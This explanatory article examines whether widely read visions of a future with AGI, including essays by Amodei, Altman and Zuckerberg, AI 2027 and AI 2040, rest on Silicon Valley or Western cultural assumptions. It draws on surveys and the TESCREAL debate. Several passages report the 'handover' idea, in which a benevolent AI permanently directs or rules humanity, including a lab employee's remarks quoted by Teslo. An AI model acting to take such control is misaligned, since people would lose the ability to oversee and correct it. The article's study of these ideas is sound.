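# Silicon Valley and Western assumptions in visions of the future with AI

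## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A post-AGI vision is a text that describes how people live and are governed once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. These visions include forecasts, policy proposals, essays by company leaders and novels. Most of the widely read ones come from a small group of English-speaking authors, many of them in or near the San Francisco Bay Area. A common criticism is that the worlds in these texts resemble the authors' own, with individuals pursuing their own projects, technology providing abundance, and property and power distributed roughly as they are now.

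A sentence in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates what the critics have in mind. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked what people would do once AI could do everything better. He answered that they could still spend years on something very hard, much as they now take up a research project, try to make it in Hollywood or start a company. Each of these is an ambition that one person conceives and pursues, and film and start-ups are careers closely associated with California. He did not list raising children, running a parish or keeping a farm going for another generation, which are also long and difficult. Three passing examples are weak evidence about anyone's values, and in the same paragraph Amodei wrote that meaning comes mostly from human relationships. Still, he saw no need to explain why striving should take this form.

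That is a cultural default, meaning a feature of an imagined world that the author neither argues for nor presents as a choice, because it is normal where the author lives. Amodei's commitment to liberal democracy is not a cultural default, because he argued for it at length. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain the lead in AI, conceded that their triumph is "perhaps not even likely", and warned that his vision contains political choices some readers will reject. Readers may find this very American, but they can dispute it because he stated it openly.

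Some features are partly examined and partly assumed. Amodei predicted "biological freedom", under which people control their own weight, appearance and reproduction. He named and defined the idea, and near the end of the essay he called personal autonomy intuitive, but he did not discuss whether a family or a religious community might have some say in reproduction. A rough test of whether an author has examined a feature is whether they name it, give a reason for it, or admit that someone might want something else. The test can give the wrong result when an author lacked the space to do so. The result also depends on who applies the test, since a reader in Palo Alto is likely to overlook assumptions that are common there.

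Forecasts need extra care, because a forecaster who includes private property may simply think it is likely to last. That defence is weaker for a proposal. For instance, *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes its scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, so whatever it leaves unexamined is part of what it recommends.

Psychologists use the term more broadly, for habits of mind as well as features of texts. In *Cultural Defaults in the Time of COVID*, Markus, Tsai and colleagues (2024) define cultural defaults as taken-for-granted ways of thinking, feeling and acting that are more common in some places than in others. Their American list includes optimism, a sense of being unique, taking control and personal choice. For Japan, Taiwan and South Korea they list realism, similarity to others, waiting and adjusting, and prevention. They do not regard defaults as errors to correct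 or as fixed traits, and they expect individuals to vary. An optimistic essay about defeating disease within a decade fits the American list fairly well, but the head of a technology company anywhere might write the same thing.

### Imaginaries and WEIRD populations

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable society that people expect technology to make possible. Science and politics scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented themselves as guardians who would contain a dangerous technology, while Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies Jasanoff's later definition to AI. That definition covers visions that are "collectively held, institutionally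 stabilized, and publicly performed", meaning that many people share the picture, organizations build it into their budgets and rules, and leaders act it out in speeches and launches.

According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, such pictures help justify spending on a technology and help explain why some possible futures win support at the expense of others. One executive's essay is not an imaginary by itself. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) treats the essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as attempts at one, because showing that people have adopted a vision would require evidence about its audience.

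WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reviewed comparative research from across the behavioral sciences and found that psychologists had been basing claims about human nature on samples drawn almost entirely from WEIRD societies. Results varied considerably between populations, in areas including visual perception and moral reasoning, and WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers. An author who writes about what "people" will want after AGI may likewise be generalizing from an unusual sample.

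The parallel with the term WEIRD has limits. The term was coined as a warning to researchers, with the advice not to split humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD halves, so a Chinese novelist and a Nigerian one cannot stand in for a single "non-Western" view. It is also too broad to isolate the influence of Silicon Valley, because most people in WEIRD countries have never worked at a technology company. Critics often treat Silicon Valley and Western influence as the same thing, but the two can be tested separately. If the visions reflect Silicon Valley, a Scottish author should write differently from a Californian. If they reflect the West, the two should agree, and both should differ from an author in Chengdu.

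### Three claims in one

The criticism makes claims about who writes visions of the future with AI, what assumptions those visions contain, and what causes those assumptions. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the others.

The authorship claim is that the people who write influential visions are unrepresentative of the people who would have to live in them. Researchers can settle this by counting, once they have decided which visions are influential. The content claim is that these texts share certain values, above all individualism, material abundance and a familiar arrangement of power and property. Close reading can support this claim, provided the reader also looks for texts that do not fit. The causal claim is that the texts share those values *because* of who wrote them. This claim gives the criticism its force, but it is by far the hardest to establish,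 since the other two could be true even if the texts are similar for another reason.

Commercial interest is an obvious possible explanation. A company leader who describes abundance is also describing the company's product. Barkett considers the view that talk of inevitability supports a firm's valuation and humanitarian language keeps regulators friendly, and judges it incomplete but not wrong. Genre also matters, because an essay about AI going well has to contain good news and a novel needs conflict, wherever the author grew up. So does the audience, since someone writing for American officials will dwell on what those officials can do. Authors also read and imitate one another.

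The last rival explanation is that anybody who thinks hard about very capable AI may end up imagining a world with cured diseases, cheap goods and no obvious answer to what people should do all day. Amodei suggested this when he wrote that many attempts to imagine a good world "inevitably lead roughly here". Yet he also complained that science-fiction visions of AI contain unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, and read like the fantasy of a narrow subculture. He may be right on both counts, since some features of these worlds could come from the topic and others from the subculture.

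Reading more Californian texts will not separate these explanations, as Barkett's study shows. Barkett found the same rhetorical structure in Altman's essay and Amodei's, despite the firms' rivalry and the two men's different styles, and attributed it to the position that leading AI companies occupy. Barkett deliberately chose two essays of the same kind to keep differences of genre out of the comparison. But any factor the essays share could still explain what they have in common, and Barkett grants that imitation and market pressure may have contributed. Altman and Amodei are also both Americans who run San Francisco companies, so comparing only their essays cannot separate the effect of their position from that of their background.

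What would help is a set of cases that differ in one respect while staying similar in others.

| Rival cause | What it predicts | Comparison that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Authors with no AI product to sell describe different worlds | Company leaders' essays against scenarios from non-profit groups |
| Genre | Novels resemble novels and essays resemble essays, in any country | British, Chinese and African science fiction |
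| Intended readers | Visions change with the public they address | Texts for policymakers against exercises in which communities write for themselves |
| The topic itself | Everyone who imagines AGI going well arrives at much the same place | An international contest with one brief for all entrants; experiments |

If background is the cause, authors who share a topic, genre and readership should still differ, and their differences should follow where they come from. But real cases differ in several ways at once. A Chinese novelist and an American executive, for example, differ in country, profession, readership and often decade. *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes comparison as the way to bring out the deepest and most taken-for-granted parts of an imaginary, but adds that interpretive comparison does not necessarily try to establish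 causes that hold across cases. Comparing texts from different places is a good way to expose default assumptions but only a fair way to explain them. Experiments that vary the author and hold the task constant can do more to explain them.

### Four questions for every case

Comparing cases works only if we ask the same questions about each. Oldenburg and Papyshev give a small example of this method, using three texts: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present-day harms. For each text, they asked about the future society, its winners and losers, the role of science, and how much room remains for human choice.

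The answers hardly overlapped. Andreessen praised markets as an individualistic route to collective benefit. The Distributed AI Research Institute wanted community leadership and the right to refuse harmful systems, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put human survival before everything else. All three have roots in the Bay Area or its technology industry, so any version of the causal claim has to allow that the region does not lead everyone there to the same vision of the future. Andreessen's individualism is also not a default in the sense used here, because he argued for it forcefully.

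A test of cultural assumptions needs slightly different questions:

1. Who wrote the vision, with whose money, and for which readers? The answer establishes the author's background and shows at once whether commercial interest or the intended audience could explain the result.
2. Whose good life does it show? The centre of the picture may be an individual, a family, a community, or beings of other kinds, such as animals and digital minds.
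3. What does plenty consist of, and who owns it? Free hospitals, large cash payments and restored forests are all forms of plenty. A world can also be rich while a handful of firms own every machine in it.
4. Who decides? Voters, governments, companies, experts, elders and AI systems are all possible answers. Some authors show the deciding, and others only its happy results.

What an author leaves out can also be evidence of an assumption. For example, an author who describes a society of great wealth without mentioning who owns the machines has probably assumed that someone owns them.

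### Why it might matter

*Better Futures* (2025), a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a reason to take more seriously the worry that even a pleasant future could be built on Californian assumptions, though its subject is value and not culture. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They choose among many cultures and groups. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

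This world would be close to the best available under what the two call "easygoing liberalism", since people in it live as they wish. MacAskill observes that people who picture utopia may well describe a society like their own with the worst flaws removed and more of what they already want. Utopias imagined this way are likely to reproduce the defaults of the culture they come from.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a world could still miss most of what is valuable. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if a 50-50 gamble between the best one and human extinction would be better than having that future for certain. A society could fall short without its citizens noticing. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote, leaving human values outnumbered. It might fill the world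 with blissful creatures that have no friendships or knowledge, when friendship and knowledge also matter. It might let whoever reaches other stars first keep them.

In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, so one mistake could remove most of the value. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of *N* factors is 1/2^*N*, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. In another of their examples, five of six factors are 0.87 or higher and the sixth is 0.03. The average factor is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

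A default assumption that most planners of the AI future share is a plausible candidate for the 0.03. Nobody checks it because nobody has to defend it, and authors with the same background will struggle to correct each other.

The strength of this argument depends on the assumption that the parts of a good future multiply together. If they add up instead, with equal weights, one failure in six reduces the total by at most a sixth. Moorhouse and MacAskill call theirs a toy model and support it partly by analogy with a person whose life goes well except for severe chronic pain. They also argue that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. Their list of possible mistakes partly reflects their own circle, since it includes failing to strike deals with the beings who may be running our world as a simulation. But they also consider views from outside it, noting that religious, conservative,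 environmentalist and socialist outlooks each see a different moral catastrophe in the present world. On some conservative and religious views, more technology would continue to erode the ways of life worth having. MacAskill advises committing to no particular vision yet and aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can still steer towards the best outcomes, whatever they prove to be.

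### The objection from origins

Rejecting a vision of the future solely because it comes from San Francisco would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by its origin. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, explains that an origin can be informative but need not determine whether the claim is true. LibreTexts' textbook entry, also titled *Genetic Fallacy*, limits the mistake to appeals to an origin that is irrelevant to the claim.

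The origin of a view matters when there is no good independent case for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the psychological causes of religious belief would not matter if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that they do matter without it. The same reasoning separates values that someone has defended from defaults, which are assumed without argument. Amodei gave reasons for liberal democracy, and a critic who replies only that he is American has not answered them. A default's only support is that many authors take it for granted, and if those authors share a background, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion. The default may still be correct, but there is not yet any reason to be confident in it.

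People do not need Californian tastes to want much of what these visions promise, such as for their children to survive an infection. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, in which 43% put healthcare among their top three priorities for the future, 38% food and water, and 35% meaningful work. When asked what would make AI beneficial for their community, respondents most often named jobs, healthcare and education, and those three led in most regions. The respondents were internet users recruited through an online platform, and two thirds were under 35, so they may agree with one another more than other people in their countries would.

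Their answers were harder to reconcile on how people should receive the benefits. If AI automated many jobs, 57% wanted free public services for their community and only 10% wanted cash. Yet 67% thought a global AI fund should send cash straight to people, and 9% preferred government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them; 56% of the respondents distrusted their own government. Hopes for health and freedom from want therefore reveal little about an author's culture. Views on ownership and decision-making reveal more, because people who share those hopes can still want societies that are owned and run very differently.

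## Who writes the influential visions

There is no agreed list of influential visions of the future with AI, so choosing the ten texts in the table below involved judgment. They appeared between 2023 and 2026 and deal at least partly with a world that has AGI or is about to get it. Each text either attracted attention outside its author's circle or came from someone whose earlier work had done so.

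Some of the evidence that these visions have attracted attention comes from newspapers and critics. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, introduced general readers to the scenario *AI 2027* and named two other texts in the table. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo criticized *AI 2040* and an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on "handover", the idea that people should let a trustworthy AI direct the future.

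This selection method almost guarantees English-speaking authors, so the table is not evidence that English speakers dominate the subject. An editor in Beijing or Lagos would start from different newspapers and choose different authors. The table can still show where in the English-speaking world these authors work. Except for Alexander, who works for himself, the place listed is the main office of the author's organization, which may not be where the author lives.

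| Text | Author | Employer or organization | Place | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) | Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Menlo Park, California | Oldenburg and Papyshev chose it as one of three texts to compare |
| *Deep Utopia* (2024) | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford, until April 2024 | Oxford | Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) had a wide readership |
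| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Formerly OpenAI | San Francisco | Widely read in policy circles, according to The Star |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Ray Kurzweil | Google | Mountain View, California | Sequel to a 2005 bestseller |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | San Francisco | The Star gave it as an example of an AI manifesto; Barkett analysed it |
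| *AI 2027* (2025) | Daniel Kokotajlo and four others | AI Futures Project, a non-profit | Berkeley, California | The subject of the column in The Star |
| "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) | Sam Altman | OpenAI | San Francisco | Altman heads OpenAI; Barkett studied Altman's writing beside Amodei's |
| *Better Futures* (2025) | William MacAskill, with Fin Moorhouse | Forethought, a non-profit | Oxford | MacAskill co-founded effective altruism; little evidence for the series itself |
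| *AI 2040* (2026) | AI Futures Project | AI Futures Project | Berkeley, California | Teslo called it the most concrete account of handover |
| "Against Against Handover" (2026) | Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's own newsletter | Bay Area | Teslo used it as the starting point for a critique |

Eight of the ten texts come from the Bay Area and two from Oxford. None come from even New York or Washington, so "Western" is much too broad a label for their origins. Altman runs OpenAI, and Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo all used to work there. Together with the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, they produced half of the texts. They do not all agree, however. Kokotajlo resigned because he thought OpenAI was acting recklessly, and he has put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity at 70%.

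The table also helps assess commercial interest, a rival explanation for why these visions look alike. Andreessen, Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman work for or invest in AI companies, and Aschenbrenner has started an investment firm. The other five texts come from a university, two non-profits and a newsletter. If all ten share the same defaults, the wish to sell a product will explain only part of the similarity. It could still explain some, because non-profit authors work among people from the companies. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, for example, work from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that houses several AI safety organizations.

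Job titles can make a group look more uniform than it is. Manuel, who posted *AI 2027* to an effective altruism forum, included short biographies of its five authors: Kokotajlo; Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy organization; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and Alexander, who volunteered to make the prose more engaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo have ties to effective altruism. None of this reveals how any of them grew up, what they believe about God or whether they have children. Surveys of the communities around them offer indirect evidence, but only about those groups as a whole.

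### Effective altruists and rationalists

Two overlapping communities, effective altruists and rationalists, read and discuss these texts most closely. Rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong, try to reason better, often using probability theory, and many of them concluded early that AI would matter more than anything else. Alexander's blog has a larger readership that overlaps with both communities. Regular surveys cover all three groups.

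| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong users, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 2,078 | 279 | 5,975 |
| Men | 69% | 81% | 88% |
| White | 75% | 78%, excluding Hispanic | 87% |
| Politics | 70% left or centre-left, 7% libertarian, 4.5% right or centre-right | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican |

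*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the blog's readers with a national sample of American adults. Half of the readers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14% of the national sample, and about 77% had no religion, compared with 27%. Among the LessWrong users, who were 32 on average, 83% had no children. Amodei's examples of a life's work did not include raising a family or running a parish, and a mostly secular and childless readership would be slow to notice the omission. These figures do not show what Amodei himself had in mind.

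Effective altruists are more international than the authors in the table. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Most lived outside any major hub, and only 5.7% lived in the Bay Area, slightly fewer than in London. Yet the Bay Area accounts for eight of the ten influential texts. The comparison is loose, since Andreessen, for example, is not part of the movement, but it suggests that writing about the future is far more geographically concentrated than interest in it.

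The movement's reach is also limited, with about 7% of respondents living in low- and middle-income countries. Half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines, and few or none came from Africa, the Middle East or South East Asia. Engagement also varies by place. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the most engaged category, compared with 24% across the United States, which may help explain why such a small city has two entries among the ten.

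All of these respondents chose to take part, and nobody knows how they differ from those who did not. Elsey and Moss warn that a city's share can rise because a local organizer reminds people to answer. About 40% fewer effective altruists responded in 2024 than in 2022. The LessWrong survey once drew more than 3,000 responses but fell to 279, few enough that the keenest users could dominate the results. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) has the largest sample, 5,975 blog readers, but the person who compared them with the American public warned that AI had written most of the analysis code. The imbalance between men and women is so large, and so similar from year to year, that it almost certainly holds in the communities as a whole. Differences of a few points in political labels are much less reliable.

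### AI experts and the American public

A better sample of people who work on AI comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. The researchers weighted the public sample to match the adult population. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and kept those who lived in the United States and confirmed that they worked on AI or something close to it. No reliable figures exist for the whole profession, so the expert results represent only those who replied.

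The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would do any good.

| Share who said so | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| I am highly concerned that AI will weaken connections between people | 37% | 57% |
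| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

Everyone in these samples lived in the United States, so differences between America and other countries can't explain the gap. People who work on AI are more likely to expect it to turn out well, whether because of the work itself or because of the sort of person who chooses it. A reader in Ohio who finds an optimistic essay about AI foreign may be reacting more to the writer's profession than to Californian culture.

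Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Women in the field were still more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom only 22% expected a positive effect. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies. If mostly male authors at AI companies write the visions, both differences would make the visions more optimistic. Three quarters of the experts thought the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so about women's views.

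The public and the AI experts had similar views on government regulation of AI. About six in ten of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that it would be too weak than that it would go too far.

### From the counterculture to the rationalists

In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, published "The Californian Ideology". They described a loose alliance of West Coast writers, programmers, artists and investors who had combined San Francisco's bohemianism with free-market economics. In their account, faith in technology united hippies and entrepreneurs despite their differences, because computer networks would give one side free expression and the other free markets, and neither would need much from government. Barbrook and Cameron thought this dismissal of government was historically wrong. American taxpayers had funded much of early computing, including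 the military network that grew into the internet, and France had put terminals in millions of homes through Minitel, a network that the state built.

Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, gave a fuller account in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He divided the young radicals of the 1960s into two camps. The New Left marched, organized and tried to win political power. The "New Communalists" gave up on politics, moved to communes and hoped to change society by changing minds with the help of good tools. Stewart Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the New Communalists in 1968. Over the next 25 years, he and his associates brought former communards together with computer engineers, partly through an early online forum called the WELL, and several members of this network went on to write for *Wired* magazine. In the process, people came to see the computer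 as a means of personal freedom rather than a machine for armies and bureaucracies.

Turner's history suggests that an author who inherits New Communalist habits will describe better tools arriving and life improving, but leave out the election, strike or lawsuit that decides who benefits. Even a generous author could easily make this mistake.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* traces links from the Extropy Institute to people in the table of authors. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1988 for people who wanted intelligence, lifespan and wealth to grow without limit. These "extropians" believed that free individuals and free markets should steer the future, and they saw optimism as almost a duty. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both part of the movement. In 1998 Bostrom helped found a more academic body for transhumanists, who want to use technology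 to transcend human limits. Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, with more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and LessWrong in 2009. Larsen did research at Yudkowsky's institute before working on *AI 2027*, and Alexander became prominent as a writer on LessWrong.

This is good evidence that the authors are connected, but weaker evidence that they inherited a set of beliefs, because some of those beliefs have reversed. The extropians thought pessimism was self-fulfilling, whereas Yudkowsky now thinks disaster from AGI is close to certain. Other ideas may have lasted, such as the expectation that machines far cleverer than people will arrive and change everything at once.

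### The TESCREAL argument

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres drew on this shared history to criticize the race to build AGI. They argued that seven related ideologies drive it, and named the bundle after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a rupture in history, cosmists want to remake the universe, and longtermists give overwhelming weight to people who may live in the far future. Globaia, which summarizes the paper sympathetically, lists Bostrom, Kurzweil, MacAskill and Alexander among the figures involved. These four wrote or helped to write five of the ten texts.

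Gebru and Torres argue that the seven groups share members and money. They cite Thiel's early investment in the AI company DeepMind, a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, and $500 million that the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic. They also say that the groups tell two versions of one story, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction, and that both serve to justify building it. In their account, the groups present paradise as the reward for building AGI and use the threat of extinction to argue that only the right people can be trusted with the work. Finally, they trace all seven ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ambition to breed better human beings.

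The first part is the strongest because grants and investments leave records that anyone can check. However, some of the figures are old, and Anthropic has since raised far more from investors with no link to any of the seven groups.

Critics mostly attack the second part for lumping opponents together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made this objection in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), as did Ozy Brennan in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024). Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, complained that the label erased people like him. The disagreements are real. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort to stop the race, while "effective accelerationists", whom Gebru and Torres treat as a newer variant of the same bundle, believe that any slowdown will cost lives. A theory that both sides want AGI built by the right people does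 not fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that the two camps may still share a picture of what AGI would be. For a study of defaults, that shared picture matters more than the disagreement, but the evidence for it has to come from the texts, because a list of who knew whom is not enough.

The eugenics argument is open to the objection that a transhumanist idea can descend from Francis Galton without being wrong. Most people who want to cure inherited disease do not want to rank human beings. The ancestry would matter if the ranking had survived too, and Gebru and Torres offer some evidence that it has, including an account by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, of an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an average IQ. One scoring system is weak evidence for a claim about seven movements, but it does raise the sensible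 question of whether visions of the future leave room for people who are not especially clever.

### Are technology founders libertarians?

Critics often call the politics of Silicon Valley libertarian. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed nearly 700 founders and leaders of technology companies, which makes it possible to test that description. The companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion, and most of the respondents were millionaires. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra says that the survey took place in February 2017 and that the team built its list of founders from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups.

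To find out which views were distinctive to technology, the team also surveyed more than 1,100 political donors, wealthy members of the general public, and students at Stanford. The founders were typically at least as liberal as ordinary Democrats, wealthy Democrats and Democratic donors on redistribution, trade and social issues, but they resembled Republican donors on regulation. The team reported in a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democratic citizens. A majority of founders agreed with a statement that government should leave markets largely alone and then redistribute the proceeds generously.

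"Libertarian" describes the founders' dislike of rules but not their support for taxes, which a consistent libertarian would reject. Someone who holds both views and imagines great wealth from AI will probably leave the machines in private hands and send everyone a share afterwards. Workers would receive money without gaining any say over how the companies run, which also fits the founders' view of unions.

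Broockman and colleagues also traced the founders' opposition to regulation partly to positive feelings toward markets and entrepreneurs. Stanford computer science students likely to enter the industry already held many of the founders' views, while biology students at the same university did not. Demographics, geography and financial interest could not fully account for the founders' attitudes. These findings come closer to testing the causal claim than anything else known about Silicon Valley's politics. They suggest that the industry attracts people with a certain outlook more than living near San Francisco produces it, so a programmer in Bangalore may share more of Altman's assumptions than a nurse in Oakland does.

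The survey, which Broockman and colleagues published in a journal in 2019, is now nearly ten years old. The founders of 2017 overwhelmingly supported Democrats, but in 2024 Andreessen and Elon Musk, among others, backed Donald Trump. These are only a handful of famous investors, and it would take a new survey of the same kind to find out how the other founders' politics have changed. More recent community surveys cover different people, but support for the label "libertarian" is similarly mixed in them. More than a quarter of LessWrong users chose it, compared with only 7% of effective altruists. Founders and authors are also different groups. Of the ten texts, only those by Andreessen, Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman were written by technology company founders who would have been natural subjects for the survey.

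### A newcomer's report from San Francisco

Teslo's *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November 2026, describes the kind of informal conversation that surveys miss. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when it appeared. It opens with an employee of a large AI lab casually remarking that once superintelligence exists, he can see no alternative to AI ruling over humanity permanently. He did not want this outcome, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in the city considered handover to a benevolent AI one of the better endings. They talked constantly about the probability of human extinction, which many put at 10% or more, and took it almost for granted that human labour would permanently lose its place. A few said they would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it.

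None of this sounds much like the Californian individualism of 1995, since people who believe that free individuals should shape the future do not usually plan to give up control of it. Teslo's acquaintances also seem far gloomier than the experts Pew surveyed in 2024. Two years of rapid progress could explain this, as could the fact that his acquaintances are lab employees in San Francisco, while Pew surveyed conference speakers from across the country.

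Teslo is one observer, newly arrived, who quotes people without naming them and writes to alarm the reader. Newcomers write down the remarks that shock them and leave out the dull ones. The essay is still useful because it records what an outsider finds strange and residents will have stopped noticing. Teslo was struck most that the lab employee spoke as if someone else had already decided what people would be for, and could not see how the rest of humanity was supposed to consent.

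## Essays by the leaders of AI companies

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has, like Altman and Amodei, published an account of a good future with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is a useful contrast because he invests in technology companies and does not run an AI lab. All four are Americans whose companies have their main offices in or near San Francisco. This shared background cannot explain much of what they disagree about, but it could explain what they agree on, which makes their agreements harder to interpret.

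Altman published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024 and "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, both on his own website. Amodei also used a personal site for *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long as "The Intelligence Age". He explained that he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. Looking back in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, he wrote that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

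Zuckerberg wrote partly for investors. He released "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025, a few hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*. In August 2026 he expanded on it in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising" in the newer letter's 6,542 words, although Meta had just earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter.

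| Author | Whose good life | What plenty consists of | Who owns or hands it out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | People with families, hobbies and ideas | Intelligence and energy | AI companies sell cheap access | Users, within "broad bounds" that society sets |
| Amodei | The sick, the poor and citizens of democracies | Health, growth and freedom | Undecided; a basic income is one possibility | A coalition of democracies and, since 2026, regulators |
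| Zuckerberg | An individual pursuing personal goals | Inventions, tutoring and new businesses | AI companies give access away or auction it | Individuals, who keep one another in check |
| Andreessen | Builders and entrepreneurs | Energy, intelligence and cheap goods | Private owners | Markets |

### A person with a project

Zuckerberg is the most open about putting the individual first. He expected AI to produce abundance, but Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, reported that he thought the real change would come at the level of the individual. TipRanks quoted a passage in which he said he wanted people to direct AI "towards what they value in their own lives". He complained that other companies meant to automate work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

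Zuckerberg's 2026 letter describes such a life in more detail. In it, everyone has an AI agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances. His own agent watches him train, plans weekend recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients. To show where progress comes from, he cites two brothers in a bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and "the kid in a garage" who thought everyone should have a computer, but no universities, public laboratories or trade unions.

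Zuckerberg also argued for this individualism, so most of it is not an unexamined cultural assumption. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he wrote. In his view, people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some of them over others, and the fair solution is to give everyone their own. But he did not examine the idea that people disagree as individuals. Villages that share grazing land and churches that run schools often disagree with outsiders as a group. In Zuckerberg's plan, "people and businesses" have agents that compete and check one another, so a congregation would have to rely on its members' separate agents or register as a business.

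Altman (2025) gave a more modest picture in "The Gentle Singularity", predicting that in the 2030s people would still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes", a life almost anyone could recognize. He also thought people would keep finding work to do for each other, because they care about other people and not much about machines. Near the end, however, he used a start-up joke in which engineers make fun of "the idea guys", who have a plan for a company and need somebody else to build it. He thought that with AI to do the building, these people were "about to have their day in the sun".

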